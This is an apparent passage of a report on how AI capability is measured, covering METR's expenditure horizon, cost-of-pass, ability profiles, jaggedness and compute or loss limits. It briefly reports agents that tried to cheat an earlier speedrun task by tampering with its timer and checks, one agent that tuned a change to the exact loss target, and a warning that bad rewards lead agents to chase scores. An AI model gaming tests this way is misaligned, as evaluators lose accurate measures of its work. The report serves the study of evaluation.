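Both main estimates are above the threshold, but both intervals include values below it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

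Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations. Its rate of improvement alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate, and knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 per cent of it. Three of the four efficiency estimates are between 0.92 and 1.17 on a logarithmic scale, so efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.2 a year. The fourth, which counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, is 0.09.

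The capability return may be lower than 3.45. Its median across the simulations is 2.01. Tadepalli took the distribution of task lengths from 96 of METR's tasks, which METR chose to cover a wide range of difficulty and which may not resemble a laboratory's workload. If very long projects make up a larger share of research than of these tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates less research. At the lowest values Tadepalli considers for this distribution and for σ, the capability return falls to about 0.54.

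Separating capability from efficiency also leaves part of the original objection unanswered. Tadepalli counts any improvement at a task AI can already do as an efficiency gain, so enough mediocre work on a single task can still replace one excellent piece of work. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this as cheaper labour. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion.

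### The case for a single stock

A model with one stock of technology needs much less data than a more complicated one. Under steady growth, two growth rates are enough to estimate *r*, whereas Tadepalli needs six inputs from different sources and periods. If the only evidence is an average rate of improvement, researchers can't tell whether a more complicated model fits better. The long record of changes to Stockfish can support a more careful estimate, but it measures only the program's strength and the testing behind it, and doesn't show which changes an AI could have made.

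The simpler model may also give much the same answer. Efficiency alone passed the threshold in 56 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, and adding the condition on capability lowered this to 49 per cent. The uncertainty about efficiency is far larger than this seven-point difference. On Tadepalli's estimates, someone with limited time would learn more by measuring efficiency more precisely than by adding a second number to the model. That conclusion would change if capability turned out to be improving much more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

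The case for a single stock is strongest if AI can do every research task. People would then no longer hold up the rest of the work, and research capacity in Tadepalli's framework would be the total amount of human and AI labour. That total would be a sufficient statistic for the speed of research. Tadepalli's equations can't represent this case, because they always leave some tasks that only people can do. Eth and Davidson start from full automation, so the shortage of human researchers that worries Tadepalli doesn't arise in their model.

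Even then, someone would have to decide what the single stock measures. Chan and colleagues would like it to include both cheaper AI researchers and better ones, but say it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. They also accept that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, a company that had automated every research task would still need to know how good its AI researchers were, as well as how many it could run.

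## Measures that use the whole performance curve

A company deciding how much research to hand over to agents has to compare them with people, and the result can change with the budget. In July 2026, METR published a catalogue of ways to summarise an agent's performance curve, some of which compare it with a person's. Each measure is again one number, so each leaves out part of the curves:

| Measure | Definition | What it uses | What it leaves out | When it fails |
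|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The agent's score at a chosen budget | One point on the agent's curve | Results at every other budget | Always has a value, but is a poor guide if the curve is still climbing |
| Score at the plateau | The agent's score once more spending hardly helps | The height of the agent's curve | The cost of getting there | The curve never levels off |
| Spending at a fixed score | The least the agent must spend to reach a chosen score | One point on the agent's curve | Whether the agent could go higher | The agent never reaches the score |
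| Human-equivalent time | The time a person needs to match the agent's score at a chosen budget | One point on the agent's curve, and the human curve | The agent's results at other budgets | No person reaches the agent's score |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest equal budget at which the agent matches or beats a person | The point where the curves cross | The size of the agent's lead before that point | The agent is ahead at every budget |
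| Saving relative to a human | The most money the agent saves on any one score, compared with a person | The widest gap in spending between the curves | Gains the agent could make after that point | The gap keeps growing, or no person can match the agent |
| Relative cost at a fixed score | A person's spending on a chosen score, divided by the agent's | One point on each curve | The ratio at other scores | The agent or the person never reaches the score |

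The catalogue also includes elasticity, which can be the same for agents of very different ability.

With a fixed budget, the evaluator's choice of limit can decide the ranking. In Prime Intellect's contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro led after a day, with 3,100 steps to Kimi K3's 3,125. After about three and a half days, Kimi K3 was well ahead, with 2,930 steps to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's 3,058.

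Researchers often track how fast AI is getting cheaper by measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score. METR points out that this cost would be a sufficient measure of ability if each new generation of models cut the cost of every score by the same factor. But new models also reach scores that older ones couldn't reach at any price, and the cost of reaching an easier score doesn't show that improvement.

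Human-equivalent time comes in two versions. METR's time horizon is based on passes and failures, so an agent that falls just short of an eight-hour human result counts the same as one that achieves nothing. The other version is the time a person would take to get the agent's exact score. It needs fewer runs to tell two agents apart, but it requires measuring the whole human performance curve, which is expensive. It also works badly if people make progress in a few large jumps.

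Several of these measures avoid the problem of arbitrary units. The expenditure horizon depends only on which curve is higher at each budget, so the score needs only an ordinal scale. METR suggests that evaluators may want to count "nines" of reliability, so that 90 per cent success is one nine and 99 per cent is two. Switching from percentages to nines would change the shape of both curves but not the budget at which they cross. Nor would it change any measure in the table that compares spending at equal scores. Spending does have to be measured on a ratio scale, and dollars meet that requirement.

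### Two robots on the same tree

On the apple tree, the agent's expenditure horizon was about 6.9 units, and it could never pick more than 50 of the 100 apples. With *x* units, the agent picks 50(1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) apples. The human would need −10 ln(0.5 + 0.5*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) units to pick as many, so the saving is that amount minus *x*. It is largest at 2.2 units, where the best plan for a shared budget switches from the agent to the human. The agent has then picked 44 apples, for which the human would need 5.9 units, so it has saved about 3.7 units.

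Now suppose the farmer could instead buy a quicker, shorter robot, which picks low apples five times as fast but can reach only 40 of the 100:

| | Original robot | Quick, short robot |
|---|---|---|
| Apples after one unit | 31.6 | 39.7 |
| Apples at the plateau | 50 | 40 |
| Spending needed for 30 apples | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Human effort equivalent to one unit | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Expenditure horizon | 6.9 | 5.1 |
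| Largest saving | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Relative cost at 30 apples | 3.9 | 12.9 |

The original robot is better by two of these measures and the quick one by the other five. The original is the better choice for a farmer who has no other workers and wants as many apples as possible, because its plateau is higher, but the quick one is better for a farmer who also employs people. If 10 units are divided optimally between robot and human, the quick robot and its partner pick about 76 apples, compared with about 75 for the original and its partner. In this case the saving correctly favours the quick robot, while the expenditure horizon favours the original.

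The horizon is useful to a farmer who must spend the whole budget on either a robot or a person. With six units, the original robot would pick more apples than a person, but the quick robot wouldn't. Relative cost is useful to someone who needs a particular number of apples. For the original robot, relative cost falls from 4.7 at 10 apples to 1.7 at 49, and at 60 it has no useful value because the robot can't pick that many.

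METR considers the saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate. The two measures are close when an agent makes nearly all its gains almost immediately. If the original robot worked ten times as fast, its saving would rise from 3.7 to 6.4 units and its horizon would stay at 6.9.

### The cost of one correct answer

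Some tasks have only right and wrong answers, and an agent can keep trying until it gets one right. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the average cost of getting there. If one attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, the agent needs an average of 1/*R* attempts, so

cost-of-pass = *C* / *R*.

A model that costs 50 cents an attempt and is right a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of $2. If it is never right, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

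The result is in dollars, so it can be compared directly with the cost of hiring someone. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is nearly always right, so an expert's cost-of-pass is the fee. For each problem they take the cheapest option, whether a model or an expert, and average over the problems. When the options were an expert and o1, a GPQA problem cost $8.07 on average. When they were an expert and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it cost $18.58. But for adding two-digit numbers, o1 cost about 400 times as much as Llama. A single dollar figure for each model would therefore have been misleading unless it came with the kind of problem it applied to. The lowest cost of solving hard quantitative problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

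The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't make the next attempt less likely to succeed. This is reasonable for repeated attempts at one problem but not for a mixed set. Suppose a model charges $1 an attempt, always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Calculating from its average success rate gives a cost-of-pass of $2, but no amount of spending would get the model to solve the other half. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost for each problem separately. If an expert charges $10 a problem, the cheapest option then costs $5.50 on average.

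To pay only $5.50, however, a company would have to know in advance which problems the model could solve. If it had to try the model first and could check answers for free, it would pay $1 every time and another $10 half the time, an average of $6. Checking usually costs something. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time at 2 cents an attempt has the same cost-of-pass as one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time at $1 an attempt. If each check costs 10 cents, a correct answer costs an average of $12 from the first model and $2.20 from the second.

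GDPval, the test based on tasks from paid occupations, has measures that include the time spent checking a model's work. In the one METR describes, a model makes one attempt, an expert reviews it, and the expert does the job if the attempt isn't good enough. If the job takes seven hours, the review takes one hour and the model's work has a 40 per cent chance of being acceptable, the expert spends an average of 5.2 hours (1 + 0.6 × 7). For this job, the model saves time if it succeeds more than about one time in seven.

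### A dollar value for agents on the nanoGPT speedrun

METR first applied the expenditure horizon to the nanoGPT speedrun. To find out what people would achieve for the same money, it asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had made training 9.8 per cent faster in total. They recalled spending about 140 hours, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent, mostly on ideas that failed.

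METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion around every record and estimate the hours behind it. The model's average was 10 hours for each 1 per cent, but it tended to underestimate. It put one record at about 7 hours, when the contributor had spent about 40 hours on reading and experiments that ended in a small change to the program. METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.62) to match what the contributors remembered, which gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

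The real cost is probably higher. METR's total was 1,650 hours for all contributors over two years, but one contributor had spent about 500 further hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. The estimate also leaves out the research papers that inspired some records. METR ignored contributors' computing costs, but these were small, since the two contributors it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records.

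In METR's July runs, each of the six agents had 32 graphics processors and up to five days, and the $10,000 limit covered both the model and its experiments. METR kept the timer and the final check in files that the agents couldn't edit, because agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look better by luck. So after the runs, METR retested at least 40 times each every program that had seemed to make progress and the three best from each $500 of spending.

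After this retesting, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. METR regards these as small compared with the $250,000 of labour people had put into the contest, and concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to it.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup encouraged the agents to run too many experiments. But cheaper runs wouldn't have raised the horizons much. Opus 4.8's total gain was about 1.5 per cent, which a person could match for about $3,750. So even if the agent had cost almost nothing, its horizon could only have risen from $3,300 to about $3,750.

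Newer models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 uses 26 per cent fewer steps than its predecessor for similar performance. By the calculation above, using fewer steps would hardly lengthen the horizon on this problem, so to do much better Opus 5 would have to find improvements that Opus 4.8 couldn't.

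The horizons also include changes that the contest would reject. For example, one agent stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time only because the agent had tuned the change to that exact target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. If only these counted, the horizons would be at most about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

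### When the curves are close together

The largest uncertainty comes from the price of human work. METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher price:

| Human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says this roughly preserves the order of the models, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. The size of the change is also uneven. Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 27 times as long when the human price rises from $1,000 to $2,500, but only about four times as long when the price rises from $2,500 to $10,000.

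The gain at the crossing point helps to explain this. If the human's work costs $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, a horizon of $3,300 means that agent and human are level at a gain of 1.32 per cent. At $10,000, they are level at 1.44 per cent. The agent's curve is nearly flat at both points, so its gain there hardly depends on the human's cost. At $1,000, they are level at only 0.12 per cent, where the agent is still improving quickly but the human is improving faster.

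A crossing point is hard to locate when the two curves have similar slopes. If an evaluator misjudges the gap between the scores by Δ*s*, the error in the horizon is roughly

Δ*x* ≈ Δ*s* / (human slope − agent slope).

If the human gains on the agent by a tenth of a percentage point for every $1,000 spent, an evaluator's error of a tenth of a point will make the horizon wrong by $1,000. If the human gains only a hundredth of a point, the same error will make it wrong by $10,000. If agents became better at improving with further spending, the two slopes would become more similar, so the measure would become less precise as agents caught up with people.

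METR also recommends using the measure only where progress is fairly smooth. If people usually make no progress for months and then have a breakthrough, a cost for each 1 per cent means little. Even on a suitable problem, earlier work by agents shortens the horizon, as it did in the apple tree example.

### When agents are ahead at every budget

Kinniment and colleagues found that on many of METR's newer coding and optimisation tasks, the best models usually match or beat the people METR tested. If an agent is ahead of people at every budget, their performance curves never cross and the agent's expenditure horizon is infinite. Two such agents would have the same horizon even if one were far better than the other.

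Suppose a robot could reach the whole tree and picked every apple ten times as fast as a human for the same money. The money it saved would grow without limit as the number of apples increased. Its human-equivalent effort would be ten times what the farmer spent on it, and so would depend on the budget. Its relative cost would be 10 at every score, so that one number would describe the robot completely. METR notes that relative cost is the only human-based measure in its list that remains useful here.

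This measure gives the same figure at every score only if the agent's curve matches the human one except for being cheaper by a constant factor. It also works only for scores that people can reach. If an agent trains a model faster than anyone ever has, nobody knows what a person would have to spend to match it. Evaluators could still compare agents with one another, or report what each further 1 per cent gain costs. METR expects to use the second approach once agents no longer fall behind people at high budgets.

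### When a developer has trained on the problem

An agent will look unusually good if its developer has already trained it on the test problem. METR asked the models it tested about nanoGPT records set after the one they started from, and none showed knowledge of any. This makes it less likely that they were reproducing other people's solutions from their training data, but their developers could still have trained them on the contest itself. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they do.

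METR expects such an agent to make very quick progress at first, which would overstate its ability, but it also warns in the same article that the horizon would be too short. The apple tree example suggests why the effect on the horizon isn't obvious. Suppose practice has taught the original robot where the low apples are, so it picks them ten times as fast. After one unit of spending it has 50 apples instead of 32, and its saving rises from 3.7 units to 6.4. Its horizon stays at 6.9 because it still can't reach the high apples. If it had also learned how to get some of those, the horizon would rise too. Both advantages would disappear on an unfamiliar tree. As a remedy, METR proposes measuring horizons on several different hard problems.

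### When people and agents work together

Researchers rarely have to choose between doing all the work themselves and leaving it all to an agent. If they know when to use the agent, the two together should do at least as well as either alone, at any budget. But people can misjudge when an agent will help, and METR cites its own earlier finding that software developers were slower with AI.

The expenditure horizon can't show how much an agent helps in a successful partnership. On the apple tree, a human who uses the original agent for the first 2.2 units is always 3.7 units ahead of a human working alone. With a total budget of 10 units, the pair gets as far as the human would with 13.7. Their curve never meets the human's, so the horizon is infinite, and it would be infinite even if the agent saved only a tenth of a unit. The saving of 3.7 units does measure the size of the benefit.

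The ideal way to measure the value of a partnership would be to compare people who use AI with people who don't. This has become difficult because many developers no longer want to work without it. METR (2026) reports that some avoided submitting tasks they might have had to do without AI, and one likened working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR thinks that shorter, more intensive experiments might make people more willing to follow the rules.

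METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in November 2026 that avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that further trains an already trained model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

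This is a relative cost at a fixed score, but the baseline is people using an older model rather than people working alone. It therefore can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a different target score might give a different ratio. It also counts only human hours, and including the cost of the agents could change the comparison considerably. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day, twice the cost of eight hours' work at METR's assumed wage.

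### Publishing the curve

Only the published curves keep all the information these measures use. A reader who has only Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 could not work out that it would be $120 if human work were cheaper, or $14,400 if it were more expensive. With the agent's curve, they could draw a new human line and read off the new horizon. If an expert costs $300 an hour instead of $150, for example, METR's 16 hours come to $4,800 for each 1 per cent. The curve also shows the agent's score at a given budget and whether the agent was still improving when the run ended.

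Prime Intellect's published results allow some of this. Readers can set a budget and see the best record each model reached within it, with a warning if a run ended before using the full budget. Prime Intellect has also published 41 full transcripts, so readers can check what an agent was doing when its progress slowed.

A curve still describes one agent on one problem, from one starting point. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in 3.6 days with one scaffold and a worse result, 2,974 steps, in 5.1 days with another, so one model can have more than one curve. To predict how an agent would perform on other work, a company would also need curves from other problems.

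## Profiles, portfolios and numbers chosen for a decision

A company can't draw a performance curve for every job it might give an agent, because new jobs keep turning up. It could instead describe each agent by how much of each ability it has, and each job by how much of each ability it requires. It could then predict how well an agent will do a job without testing it on that job.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score to a high jumper's success rate. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict a failure at three. We couldn't make that prediction if we knew only that the athlete had cleared 85 per cent of past jumps, because that figure doesn't show how high the bars were. A benchmark score has the same limitation unless someone has rated how demanding each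 question is.

### Rating what each question demands

The ADeLe Team builds profiles from its fixed list of 18 abilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. For each ability, experts wrote a rubric describing what a question demands at each level. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every question in a benchmark, so a hard chemistry question might get a high rating for scientific knowledge and a low one for attention. Plotting the tested model's success rate against the level of demand gives a curve for each ability, and the level where the curve drops shows how much of that ability the model has.

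To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, the team compares the question's ratings with the model's profile. It tested this on 15 models released by early 2025, including OpenAI's o1. It scored the predictions by the chance that a question the model got right had been given a higher probability of success than a question it got wrong. This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On kinds of task the predictor had not been trained on, scores ranged from 0.73 for a very small Meta model to 0.85 for GPT-4o. The average was about 0.80, slightly below the 0.82 for new questions of a familiar kind.

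A company could use such predictions to rank jobs from most to least promising, though it would put about one pair in five in the wrong order. It would still need trials to find out how often the agent fails, because this measure of accuracy depends only on the order of the predictions. If every predicted chance of success were 20 percentage points too high, the measured accuracy would be the same.

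The team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were testing with those the questions required. The overlap was never more than 40 per cent, and it was zero for nine of the benchmarks. Averaging benchmark scores therefore gives weight to abilities that the designers did not intend to test.

A profile on fixed scales doesn't change when other companies release new models, whereas new models and benchmarks can shift the ECI. But someone has to choose the list of abilities. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice matters little if researchers then check which abilities predict results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a simpler system that requires much less data, but experts assign levels to AI by judgement rather than from test results.

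### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues applied the method to office, factory and service work, using their own list of 18 abilities. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. The two models' ratings differed so much for attention and for remembering to do things later that the researchers dropped both abilities. They then merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that demanded a lot of one ability usually demanded a lot of several others. So even a very large collection of questions may not be enough to tell 18 abilities apart.

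The researchers profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. All six were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects. The differences between abilities were much larger than the differences between models.

To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees. Each picked the five most important activities in their work and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities it needed most. A model's suitability for an activity is then

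*S* = (Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> θ<sub>*k*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>,

where θ<sub>*k*</sub> is the model's level of ability *k* and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight that employees gave it. The number *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose that two abilities count equally, and one model has levels of 16 and 1 while another has 5 and 5. If *p* is 1, the formula is an ordinary average and the uneven model wins by 8.5 to 5. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the even model wins by 5 to 4. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean.

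The geometric mean also helps with units. Memory and social understanding have no common unit. If someone halved the unit for memory, every model's memory level would double and all the models' geometric means for a given job would rise by the same factor, so the best model for that job would stay the same. An ordinary average doesn't guarantee this. But the ranking of jobs by a given model's geometric means could change, because some jobs give memory more weight than others.

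This is a drawback because the profiles seem more useful for choosing which jobs to hand over than for choosing a model, and it is the comparison between jobs that depends on the units. Employees gave most weight to planning, memory and language in nearly every activity, and the six models had similar strengths, so one overall score would probably rank the models in much the same order as the profiles would for most jobs.

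The score also doesn't show whether a model meets a job's minimum requirements. Prunty and colleagues recommend using it to choose which jobs to try out, not to replace the trial.

### A number for unevenness

People often call AI "jagged" because it does some hard things very well and fails at some easy ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with a profile that shows how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task. They cut off the values at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary skill can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the values across tasks. They illustrate it with two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

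| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and more even. The index adds something to the average, since two models with the same average can differ greatly in unevenness. But the index is zero for any model that is equally good or equally bad at everything. Swapping Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results would also leave its index at 1.50, though a user would notice the difference at once.

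Part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may come from the tests' maximum scores. The AIME has 15 questions, and the human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so no model can score above 2.50 on the scale in the table. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 correct answers and could hardly have scored higher. The maximum for the visual puzzles is 1.57, so a model that got everything right on both tests would have an index of 0.47. The index would fall towards that value as models approached perfect scores, even if their mathematics were still improving much faster than their vision.

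The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from people who enter a difficult contest. If it came from average adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its index would be 2.0 instead of 1.5.

Morris and colleagues discuss three ways of choosing the tasks. Lists of cognitive abilities are short, but they come from the study of humans and may leave out skills that only AI has. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to understand, but one European list has about 14,000 skills. A list based on what people now use AI for would suit policymakers, but would keep changing and lag behind new uses.

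### Portfolios of evidence

Besides ability, people may want to know what AI costs, how safe it is, and whether it helps anyone at work. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, recommends a portfolio of 16 kinds of evidence, reported side by side and never averaged into one score. The portfolio includes training resources, curves of performance against spending, reliability, ability profiles, users' preferences, tests of dangerous abilities, field experiments in real workplaces, and checks of past forecasts.

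Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data couldn't support one. Of the 62 AI systems in the sample, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 systems with freely downloadable parameters had a time horizon. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, so an error in its method could affect most of the evidence.

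A portfolio shows where measures disagree. Readers might see, for example, that a model does better on tests but makes no difference in field experiments. But a reader who asks whether AI improved faster this year than last may get 16 answers based on different systems.

Keeping a portfolio comparable over time also takes a lot of work, because each measure has its own revisions. Costa compared the old and new versions of METR's time horizon for the seven systems measured on both. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.02 to 1.39. METR would need about 31 such systems to reliably detect a stretch of 10 per cent, meaning 1.1 new doublings for each old one.

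### Milestones and economic indicators

Milestones avoid the problem of scales. We can say that a chess computer defeated Garry Kasparov without a unit of chess ability. Milestones are also easy to remember, and people can agree on them in advance. However, a milestone doesn't show how close computers had come the year before, or how long the same ability took to reach an ordinary phone.

Milestones that sound general are harder to check. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but people can disagree about which work counts. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* describes a more precise definition in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, under which OpenAI would reportedly reach the goal once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check this, but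 it doesn't measure intelligence. As Notes from the Circus points out, economic value changes with demand even if the system stays the same.

Prices are easier to track. Thoughtworks' *When the best model stops being the best* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. That rate is an average across newer and older abilities. The cost falls by 66 per cent a quarter just after AI first reaches a level, but by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the cost 75-fold and the second less than fivefold.

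The total cost of using agents can also rise while prices fall. Thoughtworks reports that the research company Gartner expects the cost of running an agent on one task to rise more than fivefold through 2028, because agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots. A finance department would want to know the cost of the whole job, while someone studying technical progress would want the cost of a fixed level of performance.

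### When a choice needs one number

A buyer with a profile, a portfolio and a price list still has to choose an agent. Unless one agent is at least as good as the others in every respect, the buyer needs a way to weigh one quality against another. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a value for a particular person or company. The buyer can then rank the agents by a single number, the average value of each agent's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

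Suppose that two imaginary agents cost the same and do the same kind of paperwork. Sometimes they produce correct work, sometimes they admit that they can't do the job, and sometimes they make a mistake that nobody notices until later:

| | Correct | Gives up | Hidden mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Agent B | 55% | 42% | 3% |

A correct piece of work is worth $10 to an advertising firm, and a hidden mistake costs it $5. A payroll office also gains $10 from correct work, but a hidden mistake costs it $100. Giving up costs neither of them anything. The average value of each job is then:

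| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising firm | $6.00 | $5.35 |
| Payroll office | −$13.00 | $2.50 |

The advertising firm should choose A and the payroll office should choose B, even though both would agree on every figure in the first table. A is the better choice whenever a hidden mistake costs less than about $8.80.

Each buyer can choose an agent from its dollar figure alone, because that figure includes everything the buyer cares about. One buyer's figure is no use to the other, and it can go out of date even if the agents don't change. If the payroll office found a free way to catch 95 per cent of hidden mistakes, and a caught mistake cost it nothing, the average cost of a mistake would fall to $5 and A would become the better choice. The office would need the original percentages to recalculate, so it makes sense for evaluators to publish the separate results and let each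 buyer combine them.

The choice of reliability level has a similar effect on METR's time horizon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured at the time. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A researcher who can easily discard failures would have had good reason to switch to Opus 4.5, but someone who needs four successes in five would have had little reason to do so.

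### Gaps that grow on one measure and shrink on another

Governments often want to know whether the leading AI developers are pulling away from the rest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer can depend on the measure. It compares a leading developer, whose training budget grows exponentially, with one whose budget is fixed. Both improve because chips and algorithms get better, but the leader improves faster.

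An example with invented growth rates shows how this works. Suppose that both developers start with a time horizon of one hour. The leader's doubles every six months and the follower's doubles every year. METR's logistic curve, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, gives their success rates on four-hour tasks:

| | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's horizon | 16 hours | 256 hours | 4,096 hours |
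| Follower's horizon | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Leader's success rate | 77% | 97% | over 99% |
| Follower's success rate | 50% | 77% | 92% |
| Gap in success rate | 27 points | 20 points | 8 points |
| Follower's failures for each failure by the leader | 2.2 | 8.7 | 34 |

After the second year, the follower gets closer to the leader in success rate but falls further behind in horizon, even though the last two rows come from the same success rates.

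Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between leader and follower eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, if more compute never lowers the score. The leader gets close to the limit first, and the follower then catches up. On a measure without a limit, they find that the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming its growth is reasonably smooth. For example, if the leader's compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's threefold, the ratio of the logarithms of their compute settles at about 2.1. The gap in the double logarithm is the logarithm of this ratio, so it settles at about 0.74 instead of closing, which makes the double logarithm the borderline case.

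A measure can have a limit even when a closely related one does not. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Halving the failure rate to 0.5 per cent raises this to about 138 steps. The failure rate can't go below zero, but the task length can keep doubling. In chess, the chance of beating a given human can't exceed 100 per cent, while playing strength may have no maximum.

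Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so the expensive model's advantage will eventually become negligible for them. The other wants to hand over longer and longer projects and will always benefit from the leader's model.

The same distinction affects what export controls on AI chips can achieve. Restricting a country's chips only delays it in gaining an ability that has a natural maximum, but can preserve a lasting gap if more of the ability is always useful. Some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon, may do most of their harm once a model reaches a certain level, which many cheap models could eventually reach.

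These results are about the long run. In the example, the gap in success rates grew from nothing to 27 points before it began to shrink, and a government might have to act during those years. The follower also catches up only if it keeps getting better algorithms and chips, and catching up could take much longer if leading companies keep their best methods secret.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

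Kaplan wrote about pretraining loss to help decide how to stop AI from improving itself without human oversight. Pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which have been large at both Anthropic and OpenAI. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

A limit would also change what developers do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's concerns: developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach agents to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal.

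Loss is also hard to compare between developers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that loss depends on the text a developer uses and on how its software divides that text into tokens. The same numerical limit might therefore restrict two companies differently, unless they used the same test text and allowed for the difference in tokens.

Training compute is easier to define, but it doesn't reflect improvements in efficiency. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have excluded most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

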